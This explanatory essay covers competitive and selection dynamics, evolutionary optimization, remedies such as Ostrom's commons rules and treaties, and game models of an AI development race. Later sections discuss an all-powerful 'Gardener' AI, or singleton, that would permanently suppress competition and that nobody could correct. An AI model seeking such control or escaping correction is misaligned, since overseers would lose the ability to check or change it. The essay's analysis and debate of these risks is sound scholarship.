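Some values may be no disadvantage in competition. Suppose one investor wants to build a cathedral and another wants to build the world's largest pile of paperclips. Both can work, save and bargain in the same way until they have enough money, so wanting a cathedral doesn't put the first investor at a disadvantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the general version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, someone with better aims can do whatever a rival does to gain power.

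The assumption that people can copy their rivals' strategies fails when they care about how they live while they compete. Someone who values rest or refuses to lie can't copy a rival who gives up rest or lies to win. An enemy can threaten the children or frail people whom others want to protect. Caution can also be a disadvantage if a reckless rival acts first and happens to succeed.

The hardest rivals to match would be those that value growth for its own sake. Suppose a civilization could reach the next galaxy 1% sooner by burning all the resources of the one it occupies. The cathedral builder and the paperclip maker wouldn't do that, because they would have nothing left to use, so they could agree not to race. But an agent that cared only about spreading would burn one galaxy after another and would have no reason to accept a deal.

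According to one critic, Alexander's essay doesn't clearly separate these two problems. If competition leaves all the rivals worse off by their own standards, they have a reason to agree to stop it. But if one of them is getting exactly what it wants, the others can only prevent such rivals from arising or keep them weak, which may take an alarming amount of control.

### Cost, time, copying and defence

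If something people value slows their population growth even slightly, selection can almost eliminate it, but the time this takes varies enormously. The table shows how long the share of people who keep a pleasure that slows growth in this way takes to fall from 99% to 1%.

| Disadvantage per generation | Generations of 25 years | Generations of one week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,300 years | 21 months |
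| 1% | 23,000 years | 18 years |
| 0.01% | 2.3 million years | 1,800 years |

A 1% disadvantage would take about twice as long as farming has existed to have this effect in humans, but less than a human generation in minds that copied themselves every week. Mowshowitz can therefore be right about human history while Bostrom is right to worry about uploads.

The figures assume that copies inherit their parents' values and that the disadvantage never changes. The disadvantage might disappear if rest made minds better workers, or if the pleasure became an advantage once it was rare. It could also grow as more efficient substitutes became available through technology.

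Accurate copying could protect values from gradual change. Assadi notes that advanced AI systems need not age, could correct errors in their stored goals, and could restore an earlier version of those goals if they drifted. If humans chose the goals and gave such systems the power to enforce them, that could count as humanity choosing its future.

But almost perfect copying may not be enough. Suppose one mind in a billion loses interest in everything except making more copies, and its type grows 1% faster per generation than the rest. That type would make up half the population after about 2,080 generations, which is 52,000 years for humans but only 40 years for minds that copy themselves every week. Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent all such changes, because minds also change by learning and by combining with one another. A society that prevented them all might have to ban experiments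 and never change. He also thinks some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, so selection could favor them even if copying were perfect.

A group may keep what it has even as its share of the world keeps shrinking. Suppose two families of investors start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its income on concerts and gardens, so its wealth grows by 4% a year. The second family's share of their combined wealth falls to 28% after a century and to 1% after about 480 years. But by then the family would be about 150 million times as rich as at the start, if growth could last that long.

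Bostrom would still call this outcome a disaster, because the other family's resources could have supported far more worthwhile lives. That is a reasonable complaint about lost opportunity, but it doesn't mean that everything of value has disappeared.

The second family's safety depends on whether the first can take its property, by force or by changing the law. When two species compete for the same resources, the less efficient one usually dies out. Bostrom points out that intelligent beings can also form alliances, and that advanced minds might be able to commit to them permanently. The winning alliance could then include some of those who kept their hobbies and guarantee their safety.

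Distance might eventually provide the same protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them. Assadi describes an argument that groups with unprofitable values could compete as hard as anyone until they were safe, then live as they wished. They would first have to keep those values while behaving like their rivals for a very long time.

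## Whether a blind selection process is an optimizer with goals

If competition removes whatever doesn't help competitors win, it can seem to want those things gone. Alexander doesn't believe that Moloch exists, but he writes as if it had wishes. Biologists often write about genes and animals the same way. In *Goal attributions in biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha asks whether such statements are literally true, reflect a human bias that scientists should drop, or serve as a useful shortcut.

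Natural selection has no brain, so "evolution wants X" is false if wanting requires thought. But philosophers and AI researchers have proposed weaker standards for wanting that natural selection might meet.

### Optimizing without a mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for one of these standards, the intentional stance, by which a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. Nobody could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the currents in its circuits, but the move is much easier to guess if we assume the program wants to win. A stone doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing beyond what the law of gravity already predicts. By this standard, "evolution wants X" is true if it helps us predict what will evolve.

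In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a much smaller set of target states, even after a disturbance. A team of builders qualifies because they will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. So does a tree, which keeps growing after it loses a branch, and even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Balls bouncing around a billiard table don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all stop. Neither does a satellite, because it stays in its new orbit if something pushes it out of the old one.

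Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates two things that people call optimization. A selection process tries many options, scores each one and keeps the best. A control process, such as a guided missile, gets one attempt and must correct its course along the way. Demski counts natural selection as selection, but he describes selection as a process in which an option's quality doesn't depend on earlier choices, and natural selection doesn't always meet that condition. The artistic rats meet it, but the hawks in the game of chicken don't, because they do worse as hawks become more common.

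In *An Alien God* (2007), Yudkowsky describes evolution as closer to a designer than to pure chance, but without foresight. The nerves of the human retina run in front of the light-sensitive cells, which creates a blind spot where the nerves leave the eye. An engineer could fix this by turning the cells round and rerouting the nerves at the same time, but evolution can't, because an animal with only half of the change would be blind.

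Yudkowsky also points out that evolution has no single aim. Selection makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping, so he writes that there are as many evolutions as there are breeding populations.

### What Fisher proved

If natural selection maximizes anything, the obvious candidate is fitness. In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that average fitness increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. This variance measures how much individuals differ in fitness because of the summed separate effects of their genes. A variance can't be negative, so many biologists took the theorem to mean that average fitness never falls. Hamilton relied on this idea in his work on kinship, according to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*.

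The grooming rats have already shown that it can fall. The replicator equation shows why, if every individual is an exact copy of a single parent. The share of a type with fitness f changes at the rate x(f − f̄), so if the types' fitness stays the same, average fitness grows at a rate equal to the sum of f × x(f − f̄), which is the variance of f. If their fitness also changes, the full equation is

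df̄/dt = Var(f) + E(df/dt).

The first term corresponds to Fisher's theorem. The second is the average change in the fitness of the types themselves, and it can be negative.

Suppose the payoffs in the game of chicken determine how fast hawks and doves multiply, and that 10% of the animals are hawks. Hawks average 3.3 and doves 1.8, so hawks spread. The variance in fitness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5², or about 0.20. But each extra hawk lowers the payoffs of both types, which makes the second term about −0.34. Average fitness therefore falls at a rate of about 0.14, even though the fitter type is spreading.

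Price, who found the equation that separates selection from changed behaviour, argued in 1972 that Fisher had meant only the first term. On this reading the theorem is correct, but biologists disagree about what the first term represents. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, treats it as the part of the change due to natural selection. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, objects that selection also affects the second term. The hawk example supports Birch's objection, since hawks' payoffs fall only because selection has made hawks more common.

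Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, proves a related result that holds even if every type's fitness depends on all the others. With a suitable measure of distance, the variance in fitness gives the speed at which a population's make-up changes, but a high speed doesn't mean the population is improving.

Average fitness can also fall when payoffs don't depend on other individuals. Two genes may work well together but badly apart, and sexual reproduction keeps separating them. Birch cites a 1964 model in which selection on two genes lowers average fitness for this kind of reason.

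### Good for each or good on average

Birch separates the claim that selection maximizes a population's average fitness from the claim that it leads each individual to do the best it can. Only the second is true of the hawks and doves. Once 40% of the animals are hawks, no animal can do better by changing its behaviour, although they would all do better if none fought.

They are also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. If a disease killed half the hawks, the rest would multiply until hawks made up 40% of the population again. A population can therefore keep returning to a state that is worse for all its members than another possible state.

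Sickle-cell disease is the reverse case. One copy of the sickle-cell variant of a gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Suppose people with no copies leave 10% fewer descendants than people with one copy, and people with two leave 80% fewer. The variant then settles at one in nine of all copies of the gene. That share gives the highest average fitness possible when people choose partners without regard to this gene. But only about 20% of people are born with one copy, the best combination, and about one in 81 is born with the disease.

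Some populations never settle into a stable mix of types. Male side-blotched lizards in California have throats of three colours, and each colour tends to beat one of the others and lose to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the simplest model of this, the shares of the three types cycle forever. A disturbance moves them into a different cycle, much as a push moves Flint's satellite into a different orbit, so the population has no target state that could be called its goal.

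Birch concludes that looking for a universal law of maximization may be a mistake, and that biologists should instead show that the conditions for maximization held for a particular trait. One condition is enough time. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before a final stop at a Nash equilibrium. Genetic obstacles cause the temporary stops, and the population reaches the equilibrium only if mutations can remove them before the environment changes.

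### What goal-talk predicts

Gardner (2019) argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* that treating animals as agents is worthwhile because it produces predictions that biologists can test. He compares it to models of rabbit populations that allow fractions of a rabbit, which are useful even though no such rabbits exist. He considers Fisher's theorem important because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal, even if no organism achieves that goal perfectly.

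Fig wasps are a good example. In some species, mothers lay their eggs inside a fig, and their sons mate there with the females that hatch around them. Suppose each mother wants as many grandchildren as possible. If she has the fig to herself, she should produce only enough sons to fertilize her daughters, because extra sons would just compete with their brothers. Hamilton calculated in 1967 that if n mothers share the fig, the share of sons should be (n − 1)/2n, which is 25% for two mothers and 40% for five. Fig wasps presumably don't think about grandchildren, but they do produce a higher share of sons when more mothers lay in the same fig.

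Even animals with real desires may not want what this method assumes. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky notes that people have no instinctive revulsion against condoms, although selection favored desires that led their ancestors to leave more descendants.

Talking about goals also helps explain why blocking one means of survival often leads to the spread of another. *Staphylococcus* bacteria became resistant to penicillin by making an enzyme that destroys it. In 1959 doctors began using methicillin, which this enzyme can't easily destroy. Within two years, British researchers had found bacteria that survived methicillin by using a protein the drug couldn't block. Anyone who thought of the bacteria as wanting to survive could have predicted this. But genetic evidence suggests that the resistant strain arose in the 1940s, before methicillin existed. Nothing had planned a response to the drug,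 which killed the strain's competitors.

Some philosophers think this way of speaking does harm. *Agential thinking* recounts that Peter Godfrey-Smith accuses biologists who use it of "Darwinian paranoia", and that Dennett complains he gives little argument for the charge. Judging by the bacteria example, it is safe enough as long as the goal isn't used to explain how the change happened.

### Genes that harm their carriers

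In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha accepts describing the products of natural selection in terms of goals, as in saying that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, but he is much more suspicious of describing the process of selection this way. Wilson explains in a review of the book that Okasha also sets a condition he calls unity of purpose. Under this condition, an organism is like an agent only if its traits evolved because they served one goal, its own fitness.

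Selfish genetic elements, which spread even when they harm the organism that carries them, can break this unity. In some flowering plants, a mitochondrial gene causes male sterility by stopping the plant from making pollen. These plants pass on mitochondria through seeds but not pollen, so the gene spreads if male-sterile plants make even slightly more seeds than other plants. Okasha argues that male sterility can't be the plant's goal, but that we can treat it as the goal of the mitochondrial genes.

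Wilson asks why we couldn't say that the plant tolerates its sterility, since people also have conflicting aims and we still call them agents. We could, but if we add a new attitude whenever a prediction fails, we are no longer predicting anything.

A selfish gene can destroy the population it depends on. Hamilton (1967) describes a Y chromosome whose carriers have only sons. Suppose there are 1,000 males and 1,000 females, each female has two surviving young, and one male carries this chromosome. Carriers have twice as many sons as other males, so the ratio of carriers to other males doubles each generation. About 410 females are left after ten generations, 67 after twelve and one after fourteen. The population and the chromosome then die out.

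A population can adapt in a way that endangers its own survival, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. It appears in many models, but few researchers have studied it in real populations, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*. In a tumour model from *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism*, cells that make inefficient use of sugar spread and release lactic acid. Once these cells make up about 10% of the tumour, the acid kills cells faster than they can multiply.

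Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) ran one of the few experiments, using bacteria that gather to form spores when food runs out. Cheaters did less of the work but formed more than their share of the spores. In some cultures they spread until too few cells could form spores, and the whole population died. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists traits in nature that may help individuals while making their species more likely to die out, such as large bodies in mammals and self-fertilization in plants.

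An agent that wanted to survive might listen to a warning, but natural selection is not an agent that anyone can persuade. Yudkowsky gives the example of old elephants, which starve when their last teeth fall out, even though a painless death would not reduce the spread of their genes because they have finished breeding.

### A test for "wants"

A claim that something wants X is useful if it passes two checks. First, the person making it must name X, and whatever supposedly wants it, before looking at the outcome. Second, when the usual route to X is blocked, the process should tend to reach X by another route. Passing both checks justifies talking as if there were a goal, but it isn't evidence of planning. A planner can also react to an obstacle before it has any effect, or accept a loss now for a gain later.

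The claim "Moloch wants X" fails the first check because no single X fits all of Alexander's examples. His rats compete for descendants, his garment makers for profit and his states for security, and nothing combines these into one quantity.

It is useful to describe each rat on the island as wanting as many descendants as possible. Suppose a zookeeper makes every rat spend an hour a day on art. Selection would favour rats that used less energy on their art or found food faster in the time left, as this description predicts. But it would be misleading to say that the island wants to get rid of art, because art would spread if the zookeeper gave artists enough extra food. And if she announced her plan ten generations in advance, the rats wouldn't start adapting until it began.

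In the garment market, the description fits the firms. If a town bans them from dumping dye in the river, some may bury it or move to another town. They can also plan, for example by lobbying against the ban before it becomes law. The market doesn't plan or maximize profit. The firms with modern sewing machines ended up breaking even, because competition forced them to pass the whole saving on to customers.

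Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes markets as two nested processes. Managers learn and plan quickly but may be wrong, and bankruptcy slowly removes firms whose plans fail. In Demski's terms, the market is a selection process acting on control processes. So if an industry gets round a new rule within a month, its managers are responsible.

An arms race between two states involves almost no selection, because there are only two competitors and usually both survive. But each government has goals in the ordinary sense and can plan. After the naval agreement of 1922 limited battleships, the major naval powers competed in building large cruisers, until another treaty limited cruisers too in 1930. The governments' wish not to fall behind their rivals explains the cruiser building as well as attributing a goal to the arms race itself would, and it also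 explains why they were willing to sign the second treaty.

An arms race can still be an optimizing system in Flint's sense. If the two countries whose spending levelled off lost some of their weapons in a fire, they would rebuild to the same levels. Neither country had chosen those levels as a goal, and the levels would change if the governments came to trust each other. If they then agreed to disarm, any resistance would come from people with goals of their own, such as arms makers and generals.

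## Which remedy works against which mechanism

If nobody can punish people for breaking a public promise to hold back, whether the promise helps depends on which mechanism they face.

### A promise without enforcement

In the stag hunt, a promise can be enough, because a hunter who trusts his partner to stay has no reason to leave.

A fish farmer who promises to run her filter still gains $299 a month by switching it off, whether or not her neighbours believed her. If she cares only about money and will never deal with them again, she breaks the promise.

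In chicken, a player who promises to yield gives the other a reason to refuse to yield. Yielding is then the first player's best response, so she keeps her promise and gets nothing.

In a contest for a prize of 100, two rivals each spend 25 and expect to gain 25. If one promises to spend only 12.5 and does so, the other's best response is to spend about 23. The expected gain of the one who promised falls to about 23, while the other's rises to about 42.

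A promise not to compete has no effect on Malthusian poverty, because families in sealed valleys become poor even though they have no rivals. A promise to have fewer children could help, but nearly everyone whose descendants might use the land would have to keep the promise.

Under selection, people who keep a promise can be displaced because they keep it. Suppose firms that employ half of a town's garment workers promise not to dump dye in the river, and keeping the promise shrinks their workforce by 10% a year relative to their rivals'. After ten years they employ only 26% of the town's garment workers.

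### Assurance for stag hunts

People in a stag hunt need good evidence that the others will cooperate, or protection in case they don't. The Chinese pledges against footbinding provided evidence, because families could see who else had joined. According to figures cited by Gerry Mackie, families in one rural area south of Beijing bound the feet of 99% of girls in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919. The pledges may not explain the whole decline. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that families bound girls' feet partly to keep them at home spinning and weaving, and that factories were taking over this work.

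Deposit insurance protects against bank failures. About 4,000 American banks suspended business in 1933. Federal insurance began in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year, though many of the weakest banks had already closed.

Rival states usually need inspections as well. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

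### Ostrom's rules for a commons

Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features that the successful ones tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
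3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes cheaply.
7. The government lets them organise.
8. In large systems, small groups run local matters within larger ones.

One of Elinor Ostrom's examples was the Swiss village of Törbel. A rule dating from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Cows are easy to count, so cheating was hard to hide.

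A small fine for a first offense is safer than the fish farmers' threat to switch off every filter if one owner cheats, because it punishes the offender and leaves the other filters running.

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested promises and fines in the laboratory for *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight people drew money from a shared resource that paid less as they used it more. In the version where participants had the most to invest, they earned this share of the greatest possible gain:

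| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% |
| Fine one another without talking | 37%, or 9% after the cost of fining |
| Talk once and agree on their own fines | 93%, or 90% after the cost of fining |

In experiments, unenforced promises work better than theory predicts, and fines without any agreement can use up most of the gains they produce. The experiments involved small groups playing for small sums, but Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of real commons in 2010 and found Ostrom's principles well supported.

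Larger commons often need a government. In the 1990s, the United States capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and let their owners trade permits. Emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, although the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal.

### Turns and spending limits

A rule about who yields can settle a game of chicken, such as the one between two drivers approaching the same gap in traffic. In British trials in the 1960s, a rule that drivers entering a roundabout must give way to those already on it reduced injury accidents by about 40%.

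In contests for rank, a limit on effort can save resources without changing who wins. Britain capped spending by parliamentary candidates in 1883. Candidates were still competing for a fixed number of seats, but their reported spending fell from about £1.7 million at the 1880 election to about £1 million in 1885, even though the electorate had nearly doubled. But Parliament didn't cap spending by national parties until 2000.

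A tax on effort can reduce the waste in a contest. Suppose the two rivals for a prize of 100 must pay a dollar of tax for every dollar they spend competing. Each now spends 12.5 on the contest and pays 12.5 in tax. They are no better off, but the wasted effort falls from 50 to 25, and the government has 25 to spend on something useful.

### Fewer births

The remedy for Malthusian poverty is to slow population growth at any given income, which raises the income at which births equal deaths. In the example of the new plough, the population settled at 40,000 with an income of 10. If people had fewer children, so that the population grew only when income was above 12, it would settle at about 27,800 and income would be 20% higher.

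Birth rates can also be lowered without coercion. From 1977, a programme in Matlab, Bangladesh, brought contraceptives and health care to women's homes in about half of 141 villages. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that by 1982 fertility was about 15% lower in those villages than in the others, and that the difference lasted until 1996. Bangladesh wasn't a closed Malthusian economy, so the result shows only that such programmes can reduce births.

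Groups that still want large families could undo the gain if their children also want large families. Alexander describes the Quiverfull movement, American Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that a movement with 2% of the population and eight children per family could make up half the country within three generations if everyone else had two. But they admit that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that applied to Quiverfull families, an average of only 1.6 of the eight children would stay, fewer than the two needed to replace their parents.

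### Changing what survives

Doctors can reduce antibiotic resistance by changing which bacteria survive, though they can't persuade bacteria to give it up. Finnish doctors cut their use of erythromycin and similar antibiotics by about 40% in the early 1990s. Among one common group of streptococci, the share resistant to erythromycin fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996. Cutting use works only if resistance is a disadvantage when the drug is absent. British doctors cut prescriptions of sulphonamides, another group of antibiotics, by about 98% in the 1990s, yet resistance to them in *E. coli* didn't fall.

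A group can also remove the benefit of internal rivalry. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers eat nearly all of these eggs. Only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son, and few workers try to lay.

A third option is to shelter the type that would lose. New Zealand moved its last kakapo, large flightless parrots, to islands without the stoats and cats that were killing them. Their number rose from 51 in 1995 to about 250 in 2022. The birds are no better at surviving stoats than before, so they will need protection as long as stoats are nearby.

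| Mechanism | What can work | A wrong remedy and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Assurance, inspection, insurance against loss | Harsh penalties can keep people in the bad arrangement, as in the shock country |
| Prisoner's dilemma or commons | Enforcement, repeated dealings, Ostrom's rules | With promises alone, those who keep them pay and free-riders profit |
| Chicken | A rule about who yields | One-sided reassurance gives the other side a reason to play hawk |
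| Contest for rank | A cap or tax on effort | Giving everyone more to spend raises the bids and leaves the ranking alone |
| Malthusian growth | Fewer births at a given income | More food alone eventually leads to more people at the old income |
| Selection | Changed survival conditions, policing, a protected niche | Appeals to conscience can remove those who respond to them |

### Wilberg's case against kindness and local rules

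In *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* (December 2025), Wilberg argued that two standard remedies, unselfish values and changed payoffs, fail if Moloch is an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma. His model has a very large population of cooperators and defectors who never change type, meet in random pairs, and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs.

In this model, teaching people to be unselfish can only raise the number of cooperators temporarily. The grooming rats, for example, are always 1 unit behind the others, whether they make up 10% of the population or 99%. A population made up entirely of groomers could last, but a single defector would start the decline again. Wilberg accepts that early Christianity and Buddhism may have spread cooperation, but on the pessimistic reading of his model, those gains don't last.

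The model shows this for rats that groom everyone, but many people are unselfish only towards those who treat them well. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, simulated an agent that watches what other agents do and values their payoffs only as far as it believes they are cooperating in the same way. In an evolutionary competition, this agent beat existing strategies and sustained cooperation. It could cooperate even in one-off meetings if others could observe them. So some social preferences can spread by selection when individuals can observe one another's behaviour.

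Wilberg accepts that changed payoffs could work in principle. But he argues that they would have to change throughout the system at once, so a treaty between two countries or better rules at one AI company wouldn't be enough.

His model doesn't require that. Suppose a guard watches 40% of the rats' meetings and takes 3 units from any rat that doesn't groom. Rats that never groom lose 1.2 units per meeting on average, while a rat that grooms gives up only 1, so groomers spread through the whole population. More generally, groomers spread if the share of meetings watched times the fine exceeds what a rat gives up by grooming.

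But this result depends on the rats never adjusting their behaviour. A rat that groomed only when the guard was watching would lose just 0.4 units per meeting and replace both other types. Cooperation would then survive only in the 40% of meetings that the guard watches.

Random pairing matters just as much, because cooperators can win if they meet one another often enough. The reply *Unpacking Jonah Wilberg’s Goddess of Everything Else* suggests long-term relationships and cooperation among kin as remedies. Wilberg made a similar point in February 2026, when he added repeated meetings, networks and choice of partners to the model.

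Even in December, he thought the pessimistic model was only part of the truth. He thought payoffs might differ from one part of the world to another, and that in some parts cooperators already do better. He therefore recommended helping cooperative people and organisations outcompete the rest, so that others copy them. That is good advice for the garment industry, where labelling clean factories might bring them enough customers to grow.

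Choosing partners doesn't help when the benefits of cooperation are global, as one reader objected and as the example of grooming that helped both colonies equally showed. But a group of countries can still change the payoffs for everyone else. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted its members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later added a fund to help poorer countries comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the treaty has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Affordable substitutes made this much easier.

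### The Gardener

Alexander's remedy is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He means an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could permanently suppress all competition.

The Gardener is an example of what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another. A world government wouldn't count if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

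A singleton could apply every remedy in the table. It could punish anyone who overused a commons, guarantee hunters against loss, decide who yields, tax wasteful effort and limit births or the copying of minds. It could also change which types survive or, as Bostrom describes it, reshape the population's fitness function.

Alexander thinks nothing smaller than a singleton would be enough, because a country that keeps out dangerous technology and harsh competition still has neighbours that don't. It can be overtaken, join the race or spend more and more on keeping both out. A singleton has no such neighbours. A world government is also one of Assadi's three safeguards.

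The argument for a single global authority is strongest for selection on a global scale. People can solve a stag hunt or manage a village pasture without one, and countries addressed even ozone depletion, a global problem, by treaty.

The main danger, as Bostrom acknowledges, is that if a singleton turns bad, the whole civilization does too. When one country among many stagnates or becomes a tyranny, its people may leave, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better places. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

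If any government has a 5% chance per century of becoming a tyranny, and tyrannies last about a century, roughly one country in twenty will be a tyranny at any given time. A singleton that faces the same risk but can never recover has a 64% chance of becoming a tyranny within 2,000 years. A singleton designed to be safer might do much better, and Bostrom suggests that a good one could deliberately preserve different societies within itself. He also warns that trying to create one by force could be dangerous if the opponents are powerful.

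A human singleton might not escape competition. Alexander describes a monarch as someone who has permanently won and so has no incentive to do harm. Several readers replied that monarchs depend on generals and officials and must keep competing to stay in power. A powerful enough machine might not depend on anyone, but then nobody could correct it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the Gardener resembles what its supporters fear, an AI that seeks control of everything for its own goals. If the two differ only in whose goals win, he thinks it is harder to see what tyranny has taught people about individual rights, pluralism, and checks and balances. Alexander himself warns that perfect coordination risks producing a Stalin, but Carlsmith concludes that he is willing to take a substantial part of that risk.

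Robin Hanson, replying to Alexander in *Earth*, fears that a single global system could decay, destroy itself or stop civilization from spreading to places it couldn't control. He writes that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust cure for decay and self-destruction. He also argues that after four billion years of competition, most creatures with brains still seem to have had lives worth living, so competition isn't dangerous enough to justify gambling on an all-powerful AI. The past may be a poor guide to minds that can copy themselves, but Hanson accepts that our descendants' values will change and doesn't expect the result to be terrible.

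Hanson instead proposes testing solutions on a small scale and persuading others to adopt the ones that work. This approach suits another of Alexander's complaints, that American hospitals can't read one another's medical records, because a few hospitals in one city could share records and benefit immediately. It is much less suitable for halving the world's armies, since a country that halved its army alone might be invaded before anyone could learn from the result.

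## Which game an AI race is

AI developers often say they can't slow down because a rival would then build dangerous systems first. This argument assumes that rushing is the best choice whatever the rival does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument. Developers mainly need enforcement if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but evidence about one another if it is a stag hunt.

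### Risk that comes from incentives

People who study AI risk often divide it into misuse, by people with bad motives, and accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that this leaves out structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the incentives that parties face. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Armies that moved by rail depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and couldn't mobilise halfway. According to a prominent but disputed account, this helped cause the war, although the trains worked as intended.

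One way to recognise structural risk is to ask whether changing one person's behaviour would make much difference. Stopping a malicious user or training a careless engineer might prevent a particular harm, but if everyone is under the same pressure, somebody else will probably take the same risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what triggered the slide.

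If AI helped one country find another's nuclear submarines and missiles, the second country might fear losing them and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A war that started this way might not involve any AI weapons.

Existing competition can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, so accident risks and structural risks overlap.

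### One table, several games

Suppose two developers can each rush or take care. If only one rushes, it wins. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 20. If either rushes, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which is worth 0 to both.

If both take care, each expects 60, the average of 100 and 20. If only one rushes, it expects 80 (80% of 100) and its careful rival expects 16 (80% of 20). If both rush, each expects 48 (80% of 60). These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each of the other rows in the table changes only one belief.

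| Belief | Rush alone | Both take care | Both rush | Take care alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | 80 | 60 | 48 | 16 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The risk from rushing is 50% | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 | Stag hunt |
| Winning is worth only 30 | 24 | 25 | 20 | 16 | Stag hunt |
| Losing is worth 80 | 80 | 90 | 72 | 64 | Stag hunt |
| The risk is 80% if both rush | 80 | 60 | 12 | 16 | Chicken |

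With the starting values for winning and losing, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster passes 40%. A more valuable prize raises this threshold, but never above 50% as long as losing is no worse than a disaster, because each developer already has an even chance of winning when both take care.

A stag hunt can still end badly. If the risk is 50%, a developer should take care only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If the risk were instead 50% when one developer rushes and 90% when both do, taking care would be best whatever the rival did.

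The two developers may also disagree about the risk. A developer that puts it at 50% would take care if its rival did, but a rival that puts it at 20% would rush anyway. Better inspections wouldn't help, because they would only show the first developer that its rival was rushing.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield name five conditions that favour cooperation. Four correspond to columns of the table: a large shared gain if both take care, a large shared loss if both rush, little to gain by rushing alone, and little to lose by taking care alone. The fifth is trust that the other developer will cooperate. They recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks are negligible or that developers' interests conflict more than they do. In the table, correcting such a belief could turn a prisoner's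 dilemma into a stag hunt without any change in the technology or the law.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a contest in which each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

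Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither knows its own skill or its rival's, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so both teams stay completely safe.

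With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so each has less to lose by taking risks. All five lower their safety to 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. Halving their enmity would reduce that chance to 20%.

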